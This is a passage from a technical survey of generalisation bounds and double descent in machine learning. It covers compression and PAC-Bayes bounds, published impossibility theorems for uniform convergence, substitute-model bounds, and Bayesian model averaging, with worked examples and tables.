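The clearest improvement with size is in the work of Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They used the Pythia models, a family with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, at points in training where each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. They rounded the weights to 4 bits each. (The largest model didn't survive the rounding, so they left it out.) For a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound on the compressed model's test loss is

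training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

where C is essentially the file size in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token.

At 4 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.14 for every model. The main complexity terms are therefore also constant, with C ln V at about 1.5 nats per token and √(2C) at about 0.5. The bound still improves with scale because the other terms shrink. Training loss falls, rounding raises the loss by less, and on the curve fitted by Finzi and colleagues, the variation term Σ√C drops from about 0.28 nats for the smallest model to about 0.12 for one with 7 billion parameters.

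Finzi and colleagues also estimated complexity without using the number of parameters. This estimate is essentially the prequential regret described earlier, used here as an upper limit on how much information the model has absorbed. It grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A model with four times as many parameters, trained on four times as much text, had absorbed about twice as much information, or half as much per token. At the sizes tested, the bounds based on this estimate were worse than the 4-bit ones, but they improved faster with model size. Finzi and colleagues expect the estimate to fall below the 4-bit file size at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

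This is a success for compression bounds, but in a different setting from the second descent. The training loss of these models is around 2 nats per token, so they don't interpolate, and the training set grows along with the model. In the standard double-descent experiments, the training set is fixed in size and training error is already near zero, so the total information in the model would have to fall for the bound to tighten. Here the total rises and falls only relative to the amount of text. Wilson acknowledges that many language models are not overparametrised, and calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

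Wilson's other evidence for that bias comes from Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models tend to generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity. This suggests that larger models start with a stronger preference for simple patterns, which might help them learn. However, Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of the generated sequences, not the length of the shortest description of the model's weights. A model that has memorised a great deal of text can still generate a simple sequence, so their finding can't replace the complexity term in a bound.

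## Proven limits on bounds for models that fit noise, and the replies

The bounds computed so far for interpolating networks are close to the error rate of random guessing. Better compression might lower them, but three papers published between 2019 and 2023 prove that some kinds of bound must stay far above the test error. The papers cover different kinds of bound, and only some of the theorems apply to PAC-Bayes bounds.

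### A classifier that fails on its mirrored training set

Many generalisation bounds rest on uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every model in a class at once, on all but a small fraction of possible training sets. Shrinking the class can tighten such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, shrank the class as far as possible, to only the models that the training algorithm produces from typical training sets. They constructed cases where even the resulting bound is nearly 100% while the test error is close to zero.

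The question came from an experiment in which they trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, until each network classified 99% of its examples correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and two well-known norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, so more data made the bounds worse. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. The distance from the starting point matters for PAC-Bayes because it determines the KL divergence under a Gaussian prior centred on that point. In earlier work, the same two researchers had found that this distance does not grow with width, so it is a better guide to the effect of model size than of sample size.

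Their proof uses a linear classifier and two equally likely classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A few input features carry the signal, with no label noise. The other D features are pure Gaussian noise with a total variance of 32. Training starts from zero and adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier's score on a training example then has three parts:

- 4y from the signal
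- 32y from the example's own noise features, which are now part of the weights
- a random term from the other examples' noise, with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D)

The second part is missing on a new example, and the signal determines the prediction if D is much larger than n. With D = 1,000n, the random term has a standard deviation of about 1, and the test error is about 0.004%.

If we reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training set and keep the signal and the labels, the score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this mirrored set is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every model, so it cannot exclude each classifier's own mirrored set. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100%.

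Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved every training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, even with about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that deep networks learn decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations near the training points.

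#### Whether the theorem covers PAC-Bayes bounds

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can lie above or below training error. Nagarajan and Kolter note that it would not apply to a one-sided bound. But for code-length bounds with a data-independent prior, we can derive the same limit directly. A fixed classifier with test error ε has probability ε^n of getting n random examples all wrong. The learned classifier gets every example in its mirrored set wrong, and that set is itself a random training set. By the same reasoning as for lucky fits, this is very unlikely unless the classifier's prior weight is below roughly ε^n, which means a code length of at least about n ln(1/ε) nats. The bound for zero training error, 1 − exp(−K/n), is then at least about 1 − ε.

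This limit rises as the model grows, even though the test error falls. At D = 100n, the test error is about 11% and the bound is at least 89%. At D = 1,000n, the test error is 0.004% and the bound is above 99.9%. Extra features make the classifier more accurate, but they also lengthen its description under any prior fixed in advance.

A PAC-Bayes bound on randomly drawn models can avoid this limit. Its posterior can fix the few signal weights precisely and leave the noise weights as spread out as they are under the prior, so its KL divergence from the prior is small. But Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the limit applies to two standard ways of transferring the bound to the trained classifier. One adds the difference in error between the trained model and the random ones, and they prove only that the resulting bound is at least about 22%. This is far above the test error, but it isn't vacuous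 for two classes. The other uses margins, and their inequality gives a minimum of nearly 100% for that bound.

### Bounding a simpler substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still be useful if one applies it to a different model. For any substitute s, the generalisation gap of the trained model h splits into three parts:

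R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(s)] + [R(s) − R̂(s)] + [R̂(s) − R̂(h)]

The middle part is the substitute's own generalisation gap, which uniform convergence can bound if the substitute is simple enough. The other two parts measure how much the models differ on new data and on the training data.

For least-norm regression, Negrea and colleagues' substitute is the least-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. It does not fit the noise, so its training error is close to the noise variance σ². When a few feature directions carry most of the variance and a very large number of weak directions share the rest, a condition they make precise, the three parts add up to a bound that tends to σ², the lowest possible test error. They prove that without a substitute, no class that contains the typical least-norm solutions has a two-sided bound that settles at or below 1.5σ².

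This reply is limited because nobody can compute the substitute without knowing the true weights. It also relies on a direct calculation for least-norm regression, not uniform convergence, to find how fitted noise affects new predictions, and this effect is what makes test error peak and fall. The substitute shows that the rest of the problem is simple, but it does not explain why fitted noise does less harm in larger models.

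Their other example is closer to a full double-descent curve. The inputs are strings of bits, and the learned classifier is wrong only on strings that are missing from the training set but whose exact opposites are in it. By a simple calculation, with 1,000 training examples its average error is about 2% for 8-bit strings, 23% for 10-bit strings and 0.1% for 20-bit strings. Negrea and colleagues construct the substitute by averaging over random values of some of the bits in each training input. They use a VC bound for short strings and the substitute's bound for long ones, so the combined bound rises and then falls as the strings get longer. The shape therefore comes from switching between two bounds, each of which works on one side of the peak.

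#### A version that works on trained networks

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a related idea to compute a bound for an ordinary network. They train the target network as usual and then train a substitute that has a good bound of its own. They count how often the two networks predict different classes on unlabelled images that neither has trained on. The target's error is at most the substitute's error plus the rate of disagreement, so adding upper limits on these two quantities gives a bound on the target's error. The bound requires no assumptions about the target's architecture or training.

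They tested several ways to obtain a substitute model. In the random-subset method, the substitute is trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Pick-To-Learn chooses a small set of informative examples, and its bound includes a penalty for the set's size. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| Method | Bound on MNIST error | Bound on CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
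| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Best of the other subset methods | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Earlier bound with no substitute | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Target network's actual test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |

A norm-based bound for the same CIFAR-10 network was about 10^21 %, so the improvement is real, but most of it comes from held-out data. The random-subset bound is an ordinary test of the substitute on such data. For the CIFAR-10 compression bound, the substitute was first trained on half of the training set and then given a compressed update of only 0.03 kilobytes. Bazinet and colleagues report that this update improved the network only marginally, if at all. The PAC-Bayes substitute on CIFAR-10 had already trained on 60% or 70% of the data, and its KL divergence was only 1.6 nats. As with the earlier data-dependent priors,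 these bounds certify that the error is low but do not explain why.

A weak substitute also loosens the bound in two ways, because the bound adds the substitute's error to its rate of disagreement with the target. The CIFAR-10 compression substitute was wrong on about 15% of test images and the target on about 6%, so the two must disagree on at least 9%. The bound is therefore at least 24%, even with unlimited data. If the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had been labelled, an ordinary test on them would have bounded the target's error at about 6.4%.

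This method is useful for double descent because it measures disagreement on new images. A network that has memorised wrong labels is penalised only if memorising them changes its predictions on other images, so the entropy limit on interpolating models does not apply. If someone computed the bound at every width with the same substitute, it would probably peak at the interpolation threshold, where networks make erratic predictions, and then fall, because the disagreement term measures the double descent curve. Bazinet and colleagues use a single image network per dataset and do not vary its width.

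### Bounds computed from the fitted weights alone

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that Nagarajan and Kolter's proof depends on a model with low test error but high error on some training set. A guarantee of low test error only has to rule out models with low training error and high test error, so they prove a limit that also covers one-sided bounds.

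Their theorem applies to any bound on the excess squared error of least-norm regression that depends only on the fitted weights, the number of examples n and the confidence level, however the bound was derived. The bound must be valid for every distribution of a standard scale with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and it must not get worse by more than a constant factor when the amount of data at most doubles. For any such bound, there are problems with Gaussian features where the excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most values of n the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

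The proof pairs a hard problem with an easy one. Both have about n² features, one strong and the rest extremely weak. In the hard problem, the training set consists of about 1.39n random draws from only 2n different inputs. Half of the inputs appear at least once, and about 35% exactly once. For inputs that appear exactly once, the least-norm solution reproduces a single noisy label, so it predicts badly when the same input is drawn again with fresh noise. In the easy problem, inputs never repeat, and each label is the average of a random number of noisy values.

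Bartlett and Long set up the two problems so that averaging the labels of repeated inputs turns a training set from the hard problem into a typical one from the easy problem. This averaging does not change the least-norm solution, so the same weights arise in both problems. A bound that depends only on the weights and n must therefore be large in the easy problem to be valid in the hard one.

The usual form of a PAC-Bayes bound falls outside this theorem because it also includes the training error. In the hard problem, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, which no model can fit exactly. The construction implies that the training error there averages about 28% of the noise variance, compared with zero in the easy problem. The theorem would cover a code length or KL divergence only if it depended on the fitted weights alone and were used as a bound without the training error.

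With about n² features, the easy problems lie far beyond the interpolation threshold, where the second descent has brought the excess error close to zero. So a bound that uses only the norm of the weights cannot certify the low error there for every distribution. It must also use the training error, assumptions about the data, or both.

### Uniform convergence over interpolating models

In a 2019 talk, Mikhail Belkin said that no uniform bounds had constants tight enough to explain interpolation, and that there was "no reason they should exist." *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) gives a case where one does exist. Its regression problem has a fixed number of useful features and a growing number of "junk" features, which are unrelated to the labels. As the number of junk features goes to infinity with their total variance fixed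 at λ, the least-norm solution makes the same predictions on new data as ridge regression on the useful features with penalty λ. The junk weights fit the noise in the training labels and have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. If λ grows more slowly than the number of training examples, the excess error goes to zero.

Ordinary uniform convergence fails here because, among all weight vectors with norm no greater than that of the least-norm solution, the largest gap between training and test error grows without limit. Restricting the class to typical outputs of the algorithm still leaves a gap. If we reverse the signs of the junk features in the training set, the model predicts the negative of each noise value it had fitted, so its squared error on the mirrored set is about 4σ². Its test error is σ², so the gap is about 3σ².

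Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro then consider only weight vectors that have small norm and fit the training data exactly. Neither property is enough by itself, but for vectors with both, they prove a bound tight enough to show that the least-norm solution's test error tends to σ². The bound also covers interpolating solutions with somewhat larger norm, which is evidence that the least-norm solution generalises because its norm is small, not because of some other property.

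Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to Gaussian features with any covariance. Up to a factor that tends to 1 as n grows, every interpolating weight vector of length at most B has a test error of at most

B² × (average of ‖x‖²) / n

where ‖x‖ is the length of an input vector. Older results give a similar formula for more general data, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. The constant matters because a bound with an extra factor of 2 could never fall below 2σ², however well the model did.

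The table applies this formula to the earlier example with isotropic features, where the average of ‖x‖² is p. It uses n = 100 and σ² = 1, sets B to the length of the least-norm solution, and omits the factor that tends to 1. Test error here includes the unavoidable σ².

| Features p | Test error, no signal | Formula, no signal | Test error, ‖β‖² = 1 | Formula, ‖β‖² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 12.11 | 12.22 | 12.20 | 13.22 |
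| 200 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.51 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 2.11 |

The formula follows the second descent at almost exactly the right level without measuring test error. It includes only the norm of the weights and the average input size, and the input size could be estimated from unlabelled data. Of the complexity-based formulas discussed so far, it comes closest to explaining a second descent.

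The formula is exactly twice the KL term for moving the posterior mean from zero to w, divided by n. In the no-signal example, the KL terms of 611, 101 and 56 nats correspond to 12.2, 2.0 and 1.1, almost the same as the test errors. That part of the earlier PAC-Bayes calculation was therefore right, and the looseness came from the posterior's spread.

However, the formula isn't yet a guarantee for 100 examples. Koehler and colleagues prove their theorem with a constant of up to 66 in the correction factor. With a constant that large, the theorem applies at 95% confidence only from about 13,000 examples, and at that size the correction still doubles the bound. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, although they know of no reason why the result should not hold much more widely.

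Koehler and colleagues' result does not contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem. Koehler and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only bounds that do not use the training error, whereas their own bound applies only when the training error is zero. Their Gaussian assumption also rules out the hard problem, because that problem has only 2n possible inputs.

### No bound is tight for every algorithm and dataset

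In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that when the model class is large compared with the training set, no bound can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every distribution. This holds even for bounds that use the whole training set as well as the trained model.

Suppose a network can label d photographs in every possible way. The true labelling is chosen at random, and the network is trained on n correctly labelled examples, where n is at most d/2. One algorithm has a built-in preference for the true labelling and outputs it, so its test error is zero. Another chooses at random among all labellings that fit the training set, so it gets about half of the unseen photographs wrong, for an overall error of at least 25%. Both algorithms produce each combination of training set and chosen labelling with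 the same probability, so any estimate of the error based on that combination alone must be wrong by at least about one eighth for one of them.

The theorem covers PAC-Bayes bounds with a data-independent prior, which Gastpar and colleagues list by name. It also covers code-length bounds, because their value depends only on the training set and the chosen model. For Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST bounds, the theorem implies that any fixed choice of priors gives a loose bound for roughly half of the algorithm and distribution pairs in a construction like this one.

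I think this is the least damaging of the three results for a compression account. Code-length bounds are loose here mainly when an algorithm outputs a complicated labelling that happens to be right, which no account based on simplicity should be expected to predict. The labels of real photographs are far from random, and a prior that favours simple rules could still give a tight bound for them. The theorem also doesn't involve label noise or compare networks of different widths, so it leaves open whether a bound could follow the second descent on CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may not consider tightness in every setting important.

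They also prove that knowing the algorithm isn't always enough. In one example, inputs are strings of digits from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of the digits, modulo 11. Any two rules of this kind disagree on 91% of inputs. An algorithm that prefers some family of these rules can learn them from few examples, but a training set produced by a rule outside the family often fits a rule inside it too. For any way of estimating the algorithm's test error, there are rules for which the estimate is wrong by at least 45 percentage points at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip between the two possible errors. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for.

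### A network whose error provably rises and falls

In *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, Yu (2025) makes assumptions of both kinds and proves upper and lower bounds for networks with several layers. The lower bounds matter because an upper bound can have a double-descent shape even when the error does not. In Yu's theorem, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the network gets wider. The ratios of the peak error to the earlier minimum and to the final level grow without bound as the training set grows.

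The theorem assumes that the true function belongs to a class that very wide networks can represent with a limited path-norm. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on a variant of that norm. The upper bound is the error of approximating the true function plus the smaller of two complexity terms. The first is roughly the number of parameters divided by n, and is smaller for narrow networks. The second depends on the norm and does not grow with width, so it is smaller for wide networks.

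The crucial assumption is the strength of the penalty. The guarantee for narrow networks requires a penalty that gets stronger as the network widens, up to the threshold, beyond which a weaker penalty is enough. Yu's lower bound shows that a penalty well above the noise level pulls the network's output towards zero, so the network misses part of the signal. This missed signal produces the peak, and the second descent begins when the penalty weakens. Fitted noise contributes to neither, because the penalty prevents it at every width.

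The curve is therefore not a second descent like the one in the standard experiments, where interpolating models improve with size. Yu states that the mechanism is specific to this form of training and makes no claim about networks trained without explicit regularisation. Yu also proves that no single penalty can both keep the guarantee for narrow networks near the threshold and reach the low error of very wide ones. But losing the guarantee doesn't necessarily mean high error. In linear regression with isotropic features, the best ridge penalty at each size removes the peak.

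### The information that each successful bound adds

Each of the successful bounds uses at least one kind of information beyond a prior fixed in advance and a training set.

| Bound | Data distribution | Algorithm | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negrea and colleagues, regression | Gaussian features with suitable covariance; true weights | least-norm solution | none |
| Koehler and colleagues | Gaussian features; average squared input length | any that finds a short interpolating solution | none |
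| Yu | true function with limited path-norm; noise level | path-norm penalty that depends on width | none |
| Bazinet and colleagues | independent examples only | any | unlabelled images, plus labelled data to train or test the substitute |

Only the bound that relies on held-out data applies to an ordinary image network. Koehler and colleagues' formula requires the least information about the algorithm, but it is for linear models with fixed features. Using it on a ResNet would require replacing both the Gaussian assumption and the norm with something suitable for features learned during training.

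## Averaging over many models instead of choosing one

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's parameters, which can predict very badly near the interpolation threshold. Bayesian prediction instead averages the predictions of all the models, weighting each in proportion to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the training labels. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude version of this average that puts all the weight on one model. They expect the difference to matter most for neural networks, because many parameter settings fit the data well but predict differently.

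PAC-Bayes bounds are closely related to Bayesian prediction because both use a posterior distribution over models. However, the bounds limit the error of a model drawn at random from the posterior, which can be much higher than the error of the averaged prediction.

### The marginal likelihood as a code length

The marginal likelihood Z is the probability of the training labels, averaged over models drawn from the prior. It defines a code, fixed in advance, that encodes the labels in log(1/Z) nats. A prequential code has the same length if it encodes each label using the Bayesian prediction from the earlier labels.

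Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, connect this code length to PAC-Bayes through the identity

log 1/Z = n × (average training log loss under the posterior) + KL(posterior‖prior)

By Bayes' rule, a model's posterior weight divided by its prior weight equals the probability the model gives to the labels, divided by Z. Taking the logarithm of both sides and averaging over the posterior gives the identity.

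For example, suppose the prior gives equal weight to two models, one that gives each of ten observed labels a probability of 0.5 and another that gives each a probability of 0.9. Then Z is about 0.175, so encoding the labels takes 1.74 nats. The posterior puts 99.7% of its weight on the better model. Averaged over the posterior, the total training loss is 1.07 nats. The posterior's KL divergence from the prior is 0.67 nats, and the two add up to 1.74.

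If the log loss is bounded, only the Bayesian posterior minimises Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound, and the minimum depends on the data only through the marginal likelihood, Z. McAllester's bound trades fit against complexity differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the marginal likelihood counts the KL divergence in full, while McAllester's bound uses the square root of roughly KL/2n. The marginal likelihood and McAllester's bound can therefore rank models differently.

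If each model predicts labels rather than probabilities, and only models that fit the training data exactly count, then log 1/Z equals the KL divergence of the interpolating posterior discussed earlier. The entropy limit for noisy labels therefore applies to log 1/Z too.

Germain and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with polynomials of degree one to seven, fitted to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The marginal likelihood was highest at degree three. The KL divergence grew with every added degree, while the training loss fell sharply between degrees two and three and only slightly after that. Even the largest polynomial had fewer coefficients than data points, so the experiment shows the classical trade-off but could not have shown a second descent.

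Their bounds for squared error also include the term mentioned earlier for how widely the loss varies under the prior. In linear regression, part of this term is proportional to the number of features, p, times the prior variance. This part grows with p if the prior variance is fixed, but not if the variance shrinks as 1/p. More data does not remove the whole term, which was about 0.14 nats in their 20-feature example.

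*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) states a PAC-Bayes bound in terms of the marginal likelihood of functions instead of weights, so weight settings that compute the same function are counted together. The proof covers only networks trained by Bayesian inference, but the paper reports that SGD finds functions with close to the Bayesian probabilities, at least to first order. It uses this to explain why the bound predicts the learning curves of ordinary trained networks. Learning curves show how error changes with the amount of data, so predicting them doesn't show that the marginal likelihood follows test error as networks get wider.

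### The error of one draw and the error of the average

Germain and colleagues note that a majority vote has at most twice the average error of its members, but can have no error even when its members are barely better than guessing. Suppose 101 classifiers each get 50 out of every 101 inputs wrong, and exactly 50 classifiers are wrong on each input. Each has an error of 49.5%, but the majority is always right. A PAC-Bayes bound on the average member would be at least 49.5%, and doubling it would give a vacuous bound on the vote.

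Log loss has a similar gap. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.001, their average loss is 3.45 nats. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 nats. For squared error, the difference between the average loss and the loss of the average prediction is the variance of the predictions.

The table uses linear regression to show how much of the double-descent peak this difference accounts for. The regression has 100 examples, isotropic Gaussian features and a noise variance of 1. The true weights are drawn from the prior, with variance 1/p each, and the posterior uses the correct noise variance. The last three columns come from standard large-sample formulas. Extra code length is the number of additional nats per label in the marginal-likelihood code compared with a code based on the true weights.

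| Features p | Excess error, least squares or least-norm | Excess error, one posterior draw | Excess error, averaged prediction | Extra code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 110 | 11.2 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Averaging halves the excess error of a single draw at every model size because, when the prior is right, the true weights are distributed around the posterior mean just as a draw is. The error of a single draw has no peak either. The posterior allows for noise in the labels, so its models don't have to fit the labels exactly, and its mean is the ridge solution that removes the peak. The code length also has no peak, because directions in which the inputs barely vary add almost nothing to it. The errors of the single draw and the average both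 rise slowly with p because a fixed amount of signal is spread over more weights.

If we instead assume that the labels contain no noise, the posterior contains only interpolating models, and their average is the least-norm solution. The full peak then returns, even though the prediction averages over infinitely many models. Averaging models trained by gradient descent from many random starting points has the same outcome, provided the starting weights average to zero. In linear regression, then, allowing for noise removes the peak. Averaging alone does not, because it removes only the error that differs between draws, and all the interpolating models share the distortion caused by noisy training labels.

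### Image networks without a peak

Wilson and Izmailov tested averaging on ResNet-18s of varying width, trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels and with 20% of the labels reshuffled. They compared ordinary SGD, which gives one network, with two averaging methods. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian distribution around one solution and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. MultiSWAG repeats this for several independent training runs and averages all the predictions.

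With SGD, the networks showed double descent, especially with reshuffled labels. SWAG reduced the peak but did not remove it when labels were reshuffled. With MultiSWAG, both test error and log loss improved steadily with width, whether or not labels were reshuffled. Adding more independent runs to the average gradually removed the peak.

Wilson and Izmailov had predicted this. They argue that performance should improve steadily with flexibility if the prior is reasonable and the averaging is thorough, because flexibility only widens the range of functions available and the prior still favours simple ones. The result fits that view, but they did not compute the marginal likelihood at different widths, so it doesn't show that wider networks give a shorter description of the labels. It does show that averaging over separate training runs can remove the peak even with noisy labels, which we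 would not have expected from linear regression. Much of the peak in these networks must therefore come from error that varies between runs.

### Cheng and Spiegel's four-term bound

Cheng and Spiegel turn this observation into a decomposition of test loss. They start from the maximum-likelihood model, which is the one with the lowest training log loss, and measure how far its expected test log loss exceeds the entropy of the data, the lowest loss possible. This excess is at most the sum of four terms:

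- **Approximation and shift:** the change in the fitted model's excess loss when the closest source in the model class replaces the true source of the data.
- **Batch regret:** the term described earlier, the lowest worst-case excess loss that any predictor can achieve.
- **Prior cost:** how much higher the worst-case excess loss is for the Bayes predictor with the chosen prior than for the best possible predictor.
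- **MLE-vs-Bayes gap:** the largest amount, over all sources in the class, by which the fitted model's excess loss exceeds that of the Bayes predictor.

The derivation starts by adding and subtracting the fitted model's excess loss under the closest source in the class, which gives the approximation term. The remainder is at most its worst case over the class. Splitting it into the Bayes predictor's loss and the gap, and taking the worst case of each separately, gives the other terms. The bound can be loose because the two worst cases may involve different sources, and neither source need resemble the real data.

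Batch regret cannot fall as nested classes grow, because the best predictor for a larger class can also be used for a smaller one, where there are fewer possible sources. If the bound falls as the classes grow past the threshold, at least one of the other three terms must be falling.

#### The experiments

To see which term matters, Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 20% or 100% of the labels replaced by uniformly random ones. Widths ranged from 1 to 64 channels at 20% noise and from 1 to 128 at 100%. At each width, they trained eight networks by SGD for 200,000 steps, without momentum or weight decay.

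They approximated the Bayes predictor with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every training step so that the weights sample the posterior instead of converging to one point. Using a Gaussian prior, they ran eight chains per width, discarded the first 100,000 steps of each, and then saved predictions every 10,000 steps, for ten draws per chain. They averaged the class probabilities over the draws in each chain and then over the eight chains to get the final prediction.

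With 20% noise, the SGD networks had the usual peak in test loss, while the SGLD average had no pronounced peak. The approximation term may also change with width, so it could explain this difference instead of the MLE-vs-Bayes gap. Completely random labels rule this out. The best prediction is then uniform over the ten classes, and every network can produce it by setting its last layer to zero. The true source therefore belongs to the model class, and the approximation term is exactly zero.

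At width 14 with random labels, the SGD networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats, and the SGLD average had 2.303, which is 6.356 nats lower. Under ideal posterior sampling, the expected difference cannot exceed the MLE-vs-Bayes gap, so Cheng and Spiegel conclude that this gap is a major contributor to the peak.

They found a similar contrast on MNIST. The test loss of random forests peaked near interpolation, where a Bayesian-style average of regression trees had a much lower loss. This comparison is only empirical, because the tree average does not come from a posterior for classification.

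#### How much the gap explains

The evidence supports Cheng and Spiegel's conclusion about the size of the gap, but it leaves the cause of the second descent open. The SGLD average matched uniform guessing, which is the best any predictor can do with random labels, so the gap at every width equals the SGD networks' entire excess loss. An untrained network with its last layer set to zero would have given the same loss, 6.356 nats. The comparison therefore restates the peak as a gap without explaining why the gap shrinks in wider networks. Cheng and Spiegel acknowledge that the gap has no clean mathematical description for deep networks.

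SGLD also adds a prior and an allowance for noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The loss of 2.303 nats suggests that averaging was not the main factor. If each of the 80 draws had made an independent, confident guess on every test image, the averaged prediction would have had a loss of about 2.37 nats. The sampled networks must therefore have been much less confident, and they probably never fitted the random labels. Fitting them would have brought little benefit, because a network with uniform outputs already encodes random labels at the shortest possible average length. So although the SGLD average has no peak, it is probably not an average of interpolating models.

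A control experiment partly separates the two changes. Cheng and Spiegel averaged networks with a slightly different architecture, trained by ordinary SGD. With 20% noise, test error fell steadily with width when they averaged 32 or 64 networks. With random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in test loss but did not remove it, possibly because 16 is too few. If the 16 networks made confident, independent guesses, none would predict about 19% of the test labels, and each of those labels would add a large loss.

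Cheng and Spiegel also acknowledge that they cannot say how tight the bound is, because they did not estimate batch regret, the prior cost or the worst-case gap for their networks. The difference they measured is at best a lower limit on one term of an upper bound, and that term may not be the one that determines the real loss. They add that SGLD only approximates the posterior. Running the chains for longer or with smaller steps changed the average test loss by at most 0.019 nats, but at 20% noise the predicted probabilities still shifted noticeably, so the chains may not have converged.

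### Double descent in Bayesian models

Other work does find double descent in a Bayesian setting. *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2022) studies a family of models that includes Bayesian linear regression. It varies the number of input features instead of the number of parameters. It also varies the temperature, which here means the amount of label noise the model assumes.

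They prove that at low enough temperatures, the average test loss of posterior draws shows double descent exactly when ordinary kernel regression does. This agrees with the linear calculation, where assuming no noise brought back the peak. Yet they prove that if one tunes the strength of the prior to maximise the marginal likelihood, the marginal likelihood improves steadily with the number of features, for large enough normalised datasets. With the strength fixed at 0.01, it got worse at high dimensions in their synthetic data. The marginal likelihood, and a PAC-Bayes analysis based on it, can therefore show no sign of a peak in test loss.

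Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, define double descent differently, using the expected squared error of the posterior mean at each model size M, averaged over datasets and over true parameters drawn from the prior for that size. They use the term "Bayesian double descent" for cases where this error falls again once M exceeds the number of examples. They attribute the fall to the prior on the parameters given the model size, which acts as a regulariser.

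Their main illustration plots the test error of single fitted models, not this quantity. It fits polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine curve, using the least-norm solution beyond the threshold. Test error is lowest around degree 5, peaks around degree 20 and falls again at higher degrees. The risk in their definition cannot have an unbounded peak if the prior has mean zero and finite variance. The posterior mean has the lowest possible average error for parameters drawn from that prior, so on average it does no worse than estimating every parameter as zero. The risk could still fall beyond M = n if the prior shrinks the weights quickly enough, so their definition allows a second fall without a sharp peak before it.

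Polson and Sokolov also point out that a full Bayesian treatment would average over model sizes, weighting each by its posterior probability. This would give a single prediction, so there would be no curve over model size. Germain and colleagues show that averaging adds little to the code length. With equal prior weight on L sizes, the code is at most log L nats longer than with the best size alone. For seven polynomials, that limit is 1.95 nats.

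The model size that the marginal likelihood favours depends on how the prior changes with dimension. Polson and Sokolov's claim that it always favours models with fewer dimensions is too strong, and the Gaussian-process theorem is a counterexample.

### The Interpolating Information Criterion

The approximation that statisticians usually use for the marginal likelihood, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalises each parameter and fails when there are more parameters than examples. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, derive a replacement for models that fit the data exactly. They show that any such model has a counterpart with only as many parameters as there are labels and the same marginal likelihood, which they can then approximate by standard methods. For least-norm regression with weights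 w, the criterion (IIC) is

2 log‖w‖ + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n

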